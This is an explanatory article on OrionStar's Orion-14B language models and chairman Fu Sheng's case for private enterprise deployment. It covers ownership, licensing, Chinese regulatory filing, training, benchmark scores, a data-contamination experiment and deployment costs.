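# Fu Sheng, Orion-14B and OrionStar's case for private enterprise language models

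## Fu Sheng, OrionStar and what was released in January 2024

Orion-14B is a family of large language models that OrionStar, a Beijing maker of service robots, released on 21 January 2024. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and people use them to answer questions, translate and write. Anyone can download the Orion-14B models. OrionStar aimed them at businesses, and its chairman, Fu Sheng, used the launch to argue that companies need their own private models.

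### Basic terms

The "14B" in the name stands for about 14 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their final values are called the model's weights. Models with more parameters are usually more capable, but they need more memory and more expensive hardware. Models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and OrionStar trained Orion-14B on 2.5 trillion of them. A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, which limits the length of the documents a user can ask about.

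The first and longest stage of training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions well. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a task such as conversation.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, though its licence may restrict their use and its training data may not be public. People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through its owner's service, so they have to send their questions and documents outside their own computers. In a private deployment, the customer runs the model on servers it controls, and the data stays on those servers.

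### Fu Sheng and Cheetah Mobile

Fu's earlier career was in consumer software. He became chairman and chief executive of Keniu Software in 2009, according to a career summary by TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site. In November 2010 Keniu merged with Kingsoft Security, and Fu became chief executive of the combined company, Kingsoft Network. The company renamed itself Cheetah Mobile in March 2014 and listed on the New York Stock Exchange that May. It made utilities for phones and PCs, including the phone-cleaning app Clean Master. By 2017 it had more than 600 million monthly mobile users, about 80% of them outside China.

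Fu founded OrionStar in September 2016. Cheetah Mobile says in its company history that it went "All in AI" that same year. OrionStar makes robots that greet visitors, carry deliveries and prepare coffee, and it developed its own speech recognition, computer vision and indoor navigation for them. In early 2023 it began selling language-model consulting and applications to businesses, while its own model was still in development.

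### Who owns OrionStar

In May 2017, when Fu still controlled OrionStar, Cheetah Mobile (2017) agreed to pay about US$40 million for an expected 29.55% of the company. The deal included a warrant to buy more shares later, which could have raised the stake to 51.68%. In late 2023, Cheetah Mobile still held a minority stake of 37.74%.

On 4 December 2023, Cheetah Mobile (2023) announced the purchase of a further 35.17% of OrionStar, which raised its stake from 37.74% to 72.91%. CapEdge, an index of US securities filings, lists the announcement as a Form 6-K of the same day. TMTPost reported that the stake rose "to 35.17%", mistaking the size of the purchase for the size of the resulting stake. Fu called the purchase a "recent acquisition" on the earnings call of 7 June 2024, whose transcript appears in MarketBeat's *Cheetah Mobile Q1 2024 Earnings Report* (2024). The term is fair because the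 purchase gave Cheetah Mobile control of OrionStar, though not the whole company.

Cheetah Mobile paid the selling shareholders about US$37.6 million. About US$1.1 million of that went to Fu, who was no longer a direct shareholder of OrionStar after the sale. Fu was both a seller and the buyer's chief executive, and Cheetah Mobile's board and audit committee approved the deal. Cheetah Mobile (2024) reported in its annual results that the deal was completed in November 2023, but it has included OrionStar in its accounts only since December.

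On 12 January 2024, just before the launch, Cheetah Mobile (2024) announced that it was investing another US$16.7 million in OrionStar and converting a loan of RMB100 million into shares. An investment fund in which Cheetah Mobile held about 49.5% added RMB150 million. At the exchange rate in the announcement, the total is about RMB370 million before interest, which is consistent with the capital increase of roughly RMB369 million that TMTPost reported for that month. Cheetah Mobile expected to own 72.10% of OrionStar directly, or 73.95% counting its share of the fund. When Fu praises Orion-14B to investors, he therefore speaks as the head of both OrionStar, which built the model, and Cheetah Mobile, the listed company that owns most of OrionStar.

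### The launch and the seven models

Fu gave the keynote at OrionStar's launch event on 21 January. Its title, which began "Innovating for Enterprises in the AI Trend" and ended "Private Large Language Models are Critical", also referred to moving from enthusiasm for the technology to using it in companies. According to OrionStar's account of the event, *Orion-14B Unveiled* (2024), the theme was what the model could do once a business combined it with its own data. OrionStar promised the effect of a model with a hundred billion parameters, about seven times as many as Orion-14B has. It also announced that it was working on a larger "mixture of experts" model, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token.

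The release consisted of seven models, which OrionStar describes in the README, the introductory page of its repository on the code-hosting site GitHub:

- **Orion-14B-Base** is the base model, useful mainly to developers who want to fine-tune it themselves.
- **Orion-14B-Chat** is the version for general conversation.
- **Orion-14B-LongChat** is for very long texts. OrionStar reports strong performance at 200,000 tokens and gives 320,000 as the maximum.
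- **Orion-14B-Chat-RAG** is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant documents, for example in a company's files, and the model then answers from them.
- **Orion-14B-Chat-Plugin** is for plugin calling, in which the model picks an outside tool, such as a booking system, and fills in the inputs the tool needs.
- **Orion-14B-Base-Int4** is a compressed copy of the base model.
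- **Orion-14B-Chat-Int4** is a compressed copy of the chat model.

The last two versions are quantised, which means they store each parameter with fewer bits and lose some accuracy. The full base model uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so its 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes. With 4-bit integers, the file shrinks to 8.3 gigabytes, small enough for some ordinary gaming graphics cards. The RAG and Plugin versions matter most for the business case because they connect the model to a company's own documents and software. At the launch, OrionStar named retrieval and agents (models that act through tools) as its two key technologies.

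### How open the release was

OrionStar calls the models "open-source" in the README, which is accurate for the code. It published the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and that the owner cannot later withdraw from people who comply with it. The weights, however, come under a separate contract with many conditions, OrionStar's *Orion-14B Series Models Community License Agreement* (2024).

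The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, but it is revocable, and users may not transfer or sublicense it. The agreement ends when a user stops using the models, and the termination clause lets OrionStar end it earlier only if the user breaches it. However, the agreement does not expressly limit revocation to breaches, and OrionStar also reserves the right to update the agreement. A company that builds a product on the weights therefore has less security than it would under Apache 2.0.

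Commercial users have to register, and commercial purposes are defined broadly to include direct or indirect use for a business's operations, promotion or revenue. A firm that ran the model only for its own staff, the sort of customer Fu had in mind, would probably need to register too. However, OrionStar grants the commercial licence as soon as the applicant submits a completed form.

OrionStar forbids military use and any use that breaks Chinese or other applicable law. Users must credit OrionStar, include a copy of the agreement when they pass on the models or anything derived from them, and state what they have changed. They must also cover OrionStar's losses if a third party makes a claim against it over their use. The law of mainland China governs the agreement, and disputes that the parties cannot settle by negotiation go to the court where OrionStar is located.

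The most far-reaching term is the definition of "derivatives". A derivative of a model usually means a modified copy, such as a fine-tuned version. OrionStar also counts models trained to perform similarly by transferring Orion's "output patterns", and expressly includes using Orion to generate synthetic data for training other models. Suppose a company has Orion-14B-Chat write 100,000 sample customer conversations and trains a different developer's model on them to do the same job. The second model contains none of Orion's parameters, but it could still count as a derivative. It would then be subject to the ban on military use and the duty to register before commercial use. It is unclear how far a court would enforce this.

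The usual standard for the term "open source" is the Open Source Definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. It requires that anyone be free to use and redistribute the work, and that the licence not discriminate against particular users or fields of activity, including business. A licence that bans military use or requires commercial users to register does not meet the definition. In October 2024, after Orion-14B's launch, the Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. OrionStar's repository provides the weights and the code and settings needed to run them. Orion-14B is therefore an open-weight release, not an open-source one. Meta had also used the term loosely in 2023, when it called its Llama 2 models open source although their licence had restrictions too.

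The contract's first definition describes it as an agreement for the use, reproduction and distribution of "Yi Series Models". Yi is a family of models from 01.AI, another Beijing company. Judging by this one phrase, OrionStar probably adapted 01.AI's licence and missed a mention of the original product. The phrase is not evidence that the model itself derives from Yi, and OrionStar states that it trained Orion-14B from scratch. In July 2026, OrionStar's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still referred users to the same two licences.

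### Approval by the Chinese authorities

In the README, OrionStar also asks users not to offer the model as an internet service "without proper security review and filing", a request most Western releases don't make. It refers to rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, that took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, as TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) explains.

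Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank that ran Orion-14B on its own servers for its employees would be exempt, but it would have to follow the rules if it offered a chatbot to its customers. Private deployment therefore makes compliance simpler for a Chinese company, as well as protecting its data.

Fu told investors on the June 2024 call that the 14-billion-parameter model "has been approved by authorities for a large-scale rollout". Cheetah Mobile's company history makes a similar but not identical claim in its 2024 entry, that OrionStar's language model passed the Cyberspace Administration's "Algorithm Filing". China has two procedures with similar names, which the Guangzhou government distinguishes in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. Algorithm filing comes from older rules on recommendation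 algorithms and requires the provider to submit a description of its service and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Large-model filing is for generative AI services. The application goes from the provincial internet office to the national regulator, which publishes the filing numbers of the services that pass.

Fu's wording suggests the large-model filing, but the company history, read literally, describes the algorithm filing. The history may be using the term loosely, since the generative AI rules require an algorithm filing as well. Neither statement gives a filing number, which would settle which filing was meant, so the only evidence of the approval is the company's own account.

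If OrionStar did complete the large-model filing by June 2024, it did so fairly early. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, gives the regulator's totals as 64 registered services by December 2023, 188 by August 2024 and 302 by December 2024. Registration has since become less of a distinction. The city of Beijing alone had more than 200 registered models by January 2026, 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). Registration concerns security and legal compliance, so a model can pass without performing especially well.

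## How Orion-14B was trained and how well it did

Nearly everything public about Orion-14B's training and performance comes from OrionStar's technical report, *Orion-14B* (2024), and OrionStar ran the tests itself. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests, but they cannot check what the model was trained on because the data is not public.

### Architecture

OrionStar borrowed the design of Meta's LLaMA 2 and trained new weights. These models pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Orion-14B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads (parallel attention steps) in each, the same as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. OrionStar widened the feed-forward networks from 13,824 units to 15,360 and enlarged the vocabulary, the list of tokens the model uses, from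 32,000 entries to 84,608. Orion-14B has 14.4 billion parameters and a context length of 4,096 tokens.

The larger vocabulary helps mostly with Chinese. By OrionStar's measurements, LLaMA 2 needs about 2.5 times as many tokens as Orion-14B for the same passage in simplified Chinese, but only 8% more in English. Using fewer tokens lets the model answer faster and fit more text within its context length. Other Chinese developers had already made the same improvement. Baichuan 2 needs almost as few tokens for Chinese as Orion-14B, though its vocabulary is about 50% larger.

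### Training data and time

The 2.5 trillion training tokens came from web pages, news, encyclopaedias, books, academic papers and source code. More than 90% were English or Chinese. Japanese accounted for about 100 billion tokens and Korean for about 50 billion, together 6% of the total. OrionStar filtered out personal details, near-duplicates and low-quality text. It also removed most harmful content but kept a little so that the model could recognise it.

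Orion-14B was trained on about 174 tokens per parameter. A well-known 2022 estimate by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the best use of a fixed amount of computing power for training at about 20. The extra training is worthwhile if many people will use the model, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a larger one of similar ability.

OrionStar used 11 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, 88 in all. It reports a speed of 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per chip per second, or 352,000 to 440,000 for the whole cluster. At that rate, training on 2.5 trillion tokens would take 66 to 82 days without interruptions, which a company much smaller than Google or OpenAI can afford.

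### Did the order of the data help?

OrionStar arranged Orion-14B's training text in stages, whereas developers usually shuffle it. The theory was that a model, like a student, might learn better if the simpler material comes first. For the first 600 billion tokens, the model trained mainly on web pages and news in English and Chinese. OrionStar then added textbooks, academic papers and more languages, including Japanese and Korean, and after 1,100 billion tokens it added code as a main source.

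To see whether this worked, OrionStar tracked the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, on 5,000 English and Chinese documents that were not in the training data. The loss fell markedly at 600 billion tokens and again at 1,100 billion, when the data mix changed.

The drops are weak evidence for the schedule. The 5,000 documents came from a variety of sources, and a model gets better at predicting textbooks once it starts training on them. If OrionStar had shuffled the data, the model would have trained on some textbooks from the beginning and might have finished with the same loss or a lower one. Only a second model of the same size, trained on the same text in random order, could show whether the schedule helped. OrionStar understandably did not train one, since it would have occupied the cluster for at least two more months, but it does not report a smaller-scale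 comparison either.

OrionStar also points out that Orion-14B, which was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, performs about as well as models trained on 2.6 to 3 trillion. However, those models differ from it in many other ways, and 2.5 trillion is only 4% less than 2.6 trillion. OrionStar is wrong to claim that Orion-14B was the first large language model trained with a specific data schedule. In October 2023, Skywork-13B's developers had already described training their model in two stages, first on general text and then on specialised text, and OrionStar includes Skywork-13B in its own comparisons.

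The published schedule also stops at around 2,000 billion tokens, so OrionStar does not explain what data it used for the last fifth of training. This matters because late training can change test scores a great deal, as OrionStar's contamination experiment shows.

### The base model's scores

OrionStar compared Orion-14B with five open-weight models of 13 to 20 billion parameters. The closest competitor was Qwen-14B, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The first six tests below are from OrionStar's main table of exam and reasoning results, and the last four are from an appendix.

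| Test | Subject | Orion-14B | Qwen-14B | InternLM-20B | LLaMA 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 72.9 | 71.7 | 58.8 | 41.4 |
| CMMLU | Knowledge, in Chinese | 70.6 | 70.2 | 59.0 | 38.4 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, in English | 69.9 | 67.9 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| AGIEval | Human entrance and professional exams | 54.7 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 30.9 |
| Gaokao | Chinese college entrance exam | 62.1 | 62.5 | 45.5 | 18.2 |
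| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 56.5 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 45.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 51.9 | 61.6 | 52.6 | 29.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 7.8 | 25.2 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 20.7 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| MBPP | Programming | 29.0 | 39.8 | 35.6 | 26.8 |

Orion-14B beats Qwen-14B on five of the six main tests, by less than three points each time. OrionStar took the other models' scores from their developers or from OpenCompass, an open evaluation project, instead of testing those models itself. Small changes in the wording of questions can move a score by a point or two, so the narrowest leads mean little. OrionStar's product page describes its results as an independent evaluation by OpenCompass, but in the technical report OrionStar says it ran the tests itself, using OpenCompass's software and test sets.

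Across all 42 of OpenCompass's tests, Orion-14B averages 64.3 and Qwen-14B 62.4. More than half of that lead comes from one test, ReCoRD, in which the model fills in a missing name in a news story. Orion-14B scores 87.8 on it, Qwen-14B 42.3 and Skywork-13B 1.4. Skywork-13B does well on other reading tests, so it probably gave its answers in a form the scoring software did not accept. Without ReCoRD, Orion-14B's lead over Qwen-14B shrinks to 0.9 points, and Qwen-14B moves ahead in the "reasoning" category, which OrionStar lists as one of Orion's strengths.

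Orion-14B is clearly weak at mathematics and programming. Qwen-14B leads it by 10 to 17 points on all four tests, and on the two mathematics tests Orion-14B beats only one of its five competitors, LLaMA 2. OrionStar's main tables have no separate mathematics or programming test, and its multilingual comparison leaves these subjects out of the average English and Chinese scores. This weakness may not matter to a company that wants a model to answer questions about its staff handbook, but it should matter to one that wants help with spreadsheets or database queries. The standard has also risen quickly. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports scores of 56.7 on HumanEval and 72.8 on MBPP for Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba released eight months after Orion-14B.

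### Japanese and Korean

Orion-14B compares better with other models in Japanese and Korean. Its average over eight Japanese tests is 69.1, against 67.1 for Yi-34B, which has more than twice as many parameters, and 65.8 for Qwen-14B. It beats Yi-34B on five of the eight tests, but most of its lead in the average comes from a single test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Orion-14B's lead is larger in Korean. When the testers gave each model five worked examples, Orion-14B averaged 79.6, Yi-34B 72.1, and Polyglot-Ko-13B, a model built specifically for Korean, 73.7. Without examples, Orion-14B scored 74.5 and Yi-34B 54.2. But the Korean average covers only four tests, and Polyglot-Ko-13B scored higher than Orion-14B on two of them.

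These are good results for languages that made up 6% of the training text. OrionStar attributes them to knowledge carried over from English and Chinese. This is plausible, but OrionStar did not test it, for example by training a model on the Japanese and Korean text alone.

### The chat model

OrionStar turned the base model into Orion-14B-Chat through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of prompts and good answers. Human annotators wrote or labelled about 220,000 of the 850,000 pairs. OrionStar selected the other 630,000 from public collections, including OpenOrca and WildChat, which contain answers by OpenAI's models. OrionStar therefore trained Orion-14B-Chat partly on the output of another company's models, although its own licence restricts the same use of Orion's output.

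Many developers further train the model on people's preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). OrionStar left both for later work.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to English questions out of 10, Orion-14B-Chat scores 7.37 and Qwen-14B-Chat 6.96. On AlignBench, a similar test in Chinese, Qwen leads by 5.72 to 5.51. Orion does better than Qwen on AlignBench's writing, role-play and professional questions, but worse on mathematics and logic.

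OrionStar also had 14 people compare anonymous answers from Orion, Qwen and Baichuan 2. By its figures, each model took part in 3,562 comparisons:

| Model | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-14B-Chat | 1,172 | 1,491 | 899 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 1,101 | 1,592 | 869 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 728 | 1,601 | 1,233 |

If a tie counts as half a win, Orion scores 53.8% and Qwen 53.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, though OrionStar calls Orion's performance "exceptional". OrionStar does not give a separate result for Orion against Qwen, or say whether the 14 judges had also helped write the fine-tuning examples. If they had, they might have preferred answers that resembled their own.

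Fine-tuning also seems to have lowered Orion's test scores, from 69.9 to 61.7 on MMLU and from 70.6 to 63.9 on CMMLU. OrionStar suggests that the test prompts suit base models better than chat models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen's chat version lost only 1.5 points on MMLU and 0.2 on CMMLU. The chat scores are more relevant to businesses, since few would use the base model directly.

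### The contamination experiment

Language models are trained on large collections of web text, which may include the questions in public tests. If a model was trained on those questions, its score partly reflects memorization. OrionStar tried to avoid this problem, known as data contamination, by removing text that resembled any of its test sets from the training data. More unusually, it also measured what would have happened if it had kept that text.

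OrionStar took the passages it had removed and discarded any that exactly matched a test question. The remaining passages partly overlapped with the tests or had a similar meaning. OrionStar mixed them with ordinary text to make a 200-billion-token dataset, trained Orion-14B further on it, and called the result Orion-14B-Exam.

| Test | Orion-14B | Orion-14B-Exam | GPT-4, as listed by OrionStar |
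|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 72.9 | 92.7 | 69.9 |
| CMMLU | 70.6 | 82.9 | 71 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 85.4 | 83 |
| Lambada | 78.8 | 78.5 | 65.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.5 | 85.8 | 91.4 |

After 8% more training, a 14-billion-parameter model, Orion-14B-Exam, scored higher than GPT-4 on MMLU in OrionStar's table and beat it by more than 20 points on C-Eval. OpenAI had reported a higher MMLU score for GPT-4, 86.4, than the one in the table. These results don't mean that Orion-14B-Exam was as capable as GPT-4. The experiment shows that a developer can produce such scores without copying any test question word for word, so a filter that catches only exact copies is not enough to prevent them.

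OrionStar did not train a control copy of the model on 200 billion tokens of ordinary text, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Some may also be real learning, because a model can learn a subject from passages on the same topic as a question. Neither effect is likely to explain most of the 20-point rise on C-Eval.

To detect the problem from outside, OrionStar then collected recent internet texts that no model could have been trained on, measured each model's loss on them, and subtracted its loss on the test sets. A large gap means that the model predicts the tests suspiciously well. The gap is 0.28 for Orion-14B (2.15 − 1.87) and 0.74 for Orion-14B-Exam (2.18 − 1.44), compared with 0.30 for Baichuan2-13B, 0.46 for Qwen-14B and 0.51 for Qwen-72B.

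The measure works well for comparing Orion-14B with its Exam version, because the two models share a vocabulary and almost all of their training. The loss on the tests fell by 0.43, while the loss on new text hardly changed. The measure is much less reliable for comparing different developers' models or for showing that a model is clean. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that no single threshold separates contaminated models from clean ones, because such gaps also depend on a model's size and training. They add that it is hard to find new text that matches a test in style and difficulty. OrionStar compared the tests with general writing from the internet, which is very different from a multiple-choice exam, so even a clean model could have a gap well above or below zero.

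*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) found that perplexity, which is calculated directly from loss, identified leaked programming questions with only 40% to 50% accuracy in most cases. Orion-14B's gap of 0.28 is therefore consistent with careful filtering but does not prove it.

Independent tests found evidence of contamination in the Qwen family. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) rearranged the answer options in multiple-choice questions and checked whether a model assigned one order a much higher probability than the rest, a sign that it had memorised the question. The Qwen family showed the most leakage among the 35 open-weight models they tested. The worst cases they name are mostly later and larger than the Qwen-14B in OrionStar's tables. If Qwen-14B had the same problem, Orion's narrow lead would understate the real difference between the two models.

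### Very long texts

OrionStar has published no scores to support its claim that Orion-14B-LongChat performs well at 200,000 tokens, almost 50 times the ordinary model's context length. It left LongChat's training and evaluation out of the technical report, citing a lack of time.

OrionStar has published LongChat's scores on ten tests it chose from LongBench, a set of tests on long documents. It compared LongChat with four models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, whose context length is about 16,000 tokens. LongChat and GPT-3.5 each scored higher than the other on five tests. LongChat was clearly better at classifying Chinese news (45.5 to 29.2) and at answering questions from Chinese web search results (37.0 to 28.7). GPT-3.5 was better at answering questions about stories and about single documents in both English and Chinese. The texts in LongBench average roughly 6,700 words in English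 and 13,400 characters in Chinese, so the scores are very weak evidence of how LongChat handles 200,000 tokens.

### Memory, speed and cheap graphics cards

Int4 compression shrinks the base model to 8.3 gigabytes, less than a third of its original size, and raises its speed from 135 to 178 tokens per second on hardware that OrionStar does not name. Scores fall slightly, from 72.8 to 71.8 on C-Eval and from 70.0 to 69.2 on MMLU. OrionStar puts the loss at less than 1%, which is true of the average over its five tests but not of C-Eval, CMMLU or MMLU individually.

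OrionStar's product page also gives a speed of 31 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021. This is believable because it is below the card's limit of roughly 43 tokens per second for an 8.3-gigabyte model. The card has to read the whole model once to produce each token, and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3060 can read about 360 gigabytes per second.

However, the card also has to hold the conversation. For every token in the context, the model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, called keys and values, so that it does not have to recalculate them. With the standard formula, as given in *vToken* (2026), a model of Orion-14B's dimensions needs:

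2 lists × 40 layers × 5,120 numbers × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes, or about 0.8 megabytes per token

The ordinary model's full 4,096-token context takes up about 3.4 gigabytes, which just about fits on a 12-gigabyte card alongside the 8.3 gigabytes of weights. At 200,000 tokens, the stored context alone takes up about 164 gigabytes, and at LongChat's maximum of 320,000 it takes up 262. Compressing the weights does not reduce this. Compressing the stored context to 4 bits would, but 200,000 tokens would still need about 41 gigabytes. OrionStar advertises long context and cheap graphics cards on the same page, but a customer cannot use the long context on a cheap card.

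The calculation assumes that LongChat stores separate keys and values for each of its 40 attention heads, as the ordinary chat model does. Some newer models share them between heads, which saves memory and reduces the number of parameters. LongChat's weight files, listed on the page for OrionStarAI's *Orion-14B-LongChat*, total 29.0 gigabytes, or 14.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which matches the design without sharing. If the 40 heads shared eight sets of keys and values, the files would total about 25.6 gigabytes.

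Sharing greatly reduces the memory needed per token. Yi-34B uses it and needs only 240 kilobytes, according to *vAttention* (2024). That is less than a third of Orion-14B's figure, although Yi-34B is more than twice the size. Open models have since made much better use of cheap hardware. *Can an RTX 3060 Run 35B?* (2026) reports that a PC with a 12-gigabyte RTX 3060 can run Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a 64,000-token context while the CPU handles part of the model.

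## Fu Sheng's argument for mid-sized models on a company's own servers

Fu made the case for models like Orion-14B in the launch keynote, on Cheetah Mobile's investor call of 7 June 2024 and at a conference that July. Fu argued that large companies will not send internal documents to a public model, and that a model with a little over 10 billion parameters, connected to a company's own data, can do most of what they need. It also costs less because it runs on one or two servers, so Fu considered paying for a closed model mostly a waste of money. Fu also thought the largest models were improving more slowly, which would help companies that build applications on top of models.

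### Data security

China's cloud companies were in a price war when Fu spoke to investors. In May 2024 Baidu stopped charging for three of its lighter ERNIE models, according to its management in Statementdog's call transcript *百度 (BIDU) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba Cloud cut the price of its flagship model by 97% on 21 May, according to Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024).

On the June call, an analyst whom MarketBeat identifies as Miranda Zhuang of Bank of America asked why businesses still needed private deployment when cloud providers were selling standard tools and cutting prices, in some cases to zero. An AI interpreter translated Fu's answers from Chinese into English, so the wording in Statementdog's *Cheetah Mobile Inc (CMCM) 2024 Q1 法說會逐字稿* is rough, but his reasoning is clear enough.

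Fu answered mainly with data security. For a model to be useful, employees have to give it internal documents, many of them sensitive, and larger companies worry about this more. Fu added that companies' internal data becomes an important source once developers have used up the data on the internet, implying that a provider might train on its customers' documents. According to Fu, practically every company above a certain size insisted on private deployment, which was also cheap because it required only one or two servers. Later in the call, Fu said that a single higher-end server would probably be enough.

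Fu's evidence was what OrionStar heard from its own customers, and a company that contacts a seller of private deployment is more likely than most to want it. Many other companies were choosing the cloud. Longport reports that Alibaba Cloud's hosted model platform, Bailian, grew from 90,000 business customers to 230,000 in two months. That figure doesn't show how many were large companies or whether they uploaded anything sensitive, so Fu could still be right about large firms. Gartner (2024), a research company, expected the price cuts to have very little effect on Chinese businesses at first, but predicted that these businesses would gradually move their AI from their own premises to the cloud.

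Fu also used "private deployment" to mean either a model inside the company's own network, which the most security-conscious customers wanted, or a model on rented cloud servers that only one customer could use. A company that accepts the second arrangement already trusts an outside firm to hold its data. It objects to sharing a service with other customers, and the developer of a closed model could also address that by offering it a separate copy.

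### How good a mid-sized model has to be

At the launch, OrionStar claimed that Orion-14B, combined with a company's data, could match the results of a hundred-billion-parameter model. In June Fu made a more modest claim, that models of just over 10 billion parameters can meet the basic requirements of most business applications. The interpreter's English has "300 billion" in one sentence, probably a mistranslation of 30 billion, which Chinese expresses as 300 units of 100 million.

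OrionStar's technical report contains no test of the launch claim. A fair test would give Orion-14B and a much larger model the same company documents and questions. Because the documents would help both models, the smaller one would match the larger one only when the main difficulty is finding the right passage, such as the line in the staff handbook that states how many days of leave new parents get. The larger model's better reasoning would still give it an advantage on a question that requires reconciling three contracts.

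The modest claim is more plausible, and Fu qualified it. Fu conceded to TMTPost in July that open models had not overtaken closed ones such as GPT-4 in overall capability, but said they were sufficient in many specific situations. On the June call, Fu said that current models' reasoning fell well short of what businesses needed and that customers were not satisfied with a model that only answered professional questions. OrionStar therefore built what Fu called an "application suite" around the model. In Fu's example, an employee asks how to get a document processed, and the software requests an ID number and looks it up in the company's system.

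The application suite also helps address an objection from Robin Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese), Baidu's founder and chief executive. Li argued in July that a company that modifies an open model ends up with a "standalone model" that misses later upgrades, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024). Fu had already answered a similar question on the June call. He said few businesses have enough data for extensive fine-tuning to make much difference, so most of OrionStar's work goes into connecting models to their internal systems. Those connections keep working when a customer switches to a newer model. This is a good answer, but it makes Orion-14B itself replaceable. Fu seemed content with that, telling investors that OrionStar also supplied other developers' open models and that there were already enough language models to meet demand.

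By January 2026 Fu was applying a stricter standard, saying in an interview published as DataYuan's *AI Hits the "1% Wall"* (2026) that businesses would not accept AI agents with less than 98% accuracy for work such as financial analysis or writing code. Small error rates matter because agents work in steps. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, a ten-step task succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). Fu's solution was to "narrow the scope", giving an agent fewer kinds of task so that it makes fewer mistakes. That solution fits the modest claim for mid-sized models much better than the launch claim.

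### What a private server costs

Whether a private server is cheaper than a hosted model depends on how much a company uses it:

Break-even tokens per year = yearly cost of the server ÷ hosted model's price per token

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) give prices for this calculation in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They price an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card that can run an open model of about 30 billion parameters, at $2,000, or $667 a year over three years. Electricity adds about $182 a year if the card runs throughout office hours, for a total of about $849.

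OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $10 per million output tokens. Pan and colleagues count two output tokens for every input token, which gives an average of $7.08 per million. Dividing $849 by $7.08 gives a break-even point of 120 million tokens a year, or 10 million a month. Other prices change the result enormously:

| Yearly cost of the server | Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even tokens per month |
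|---|---|---|
| $849 | $55.00 (Claude 4 Opus, 2025) | 1.3 million |
| $849 | $7.08 (GPT-5, 2025) | 10 million |
| $849 | $0.21 (GPT-5 after a 97% price cut) | 333 million |
| $849 | $0 (Baidu's lighter ERNIE models, May 2024) | Never breaks even |
| $10,849, including $10,000 for staff | $7.08 (GPT-5, 2025) | 128 million |

Pan and colleagues estimate that the card produces about 114 million tokens a month during office hours when it runs Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. A price cut as deep as Alibaba's in 2024 would therefore raise the break-even point above the card's output. Paying someone $10,000 a year to look after the system would do the same. That figure is illustrative and would cover only a small part of an engineer's time. Pan and colleagues leave out staff costs and count only the cost of the graphics card, not the rest of the server.

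They calculate that the card pays for itself in 2.5 months compared with GPT-5, but this assumes it runs at full speed throughout office hours. They also recommend small models to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month. At 10 million, a company would save only about $70 a month, and the card would take about 29 months to pay for itself.

The comparison with GPT-5 also favors Fu's argument, because GPT-5 is much stronger than Orion-14B. A company satisfied with a mid-sized model could also use a cheap hosted one. Baidu was offering such models for free when Fu spoke to investors, and prices fell again in January 2025 after new releases from DeepSeek and ByteDance (Fortune, 2025).

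Robin Li made a related point in a speech to Baidu employees, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). Many customers share the chips that run a hosted model, and Li said Baidu kept the chips for its ERNIE models more than 90% busy. A private server may be idle most of the day, but its owner still pays the full cost. If it is busy 9% of the time, each token costs ten times as much as on the same hardware at 90%.

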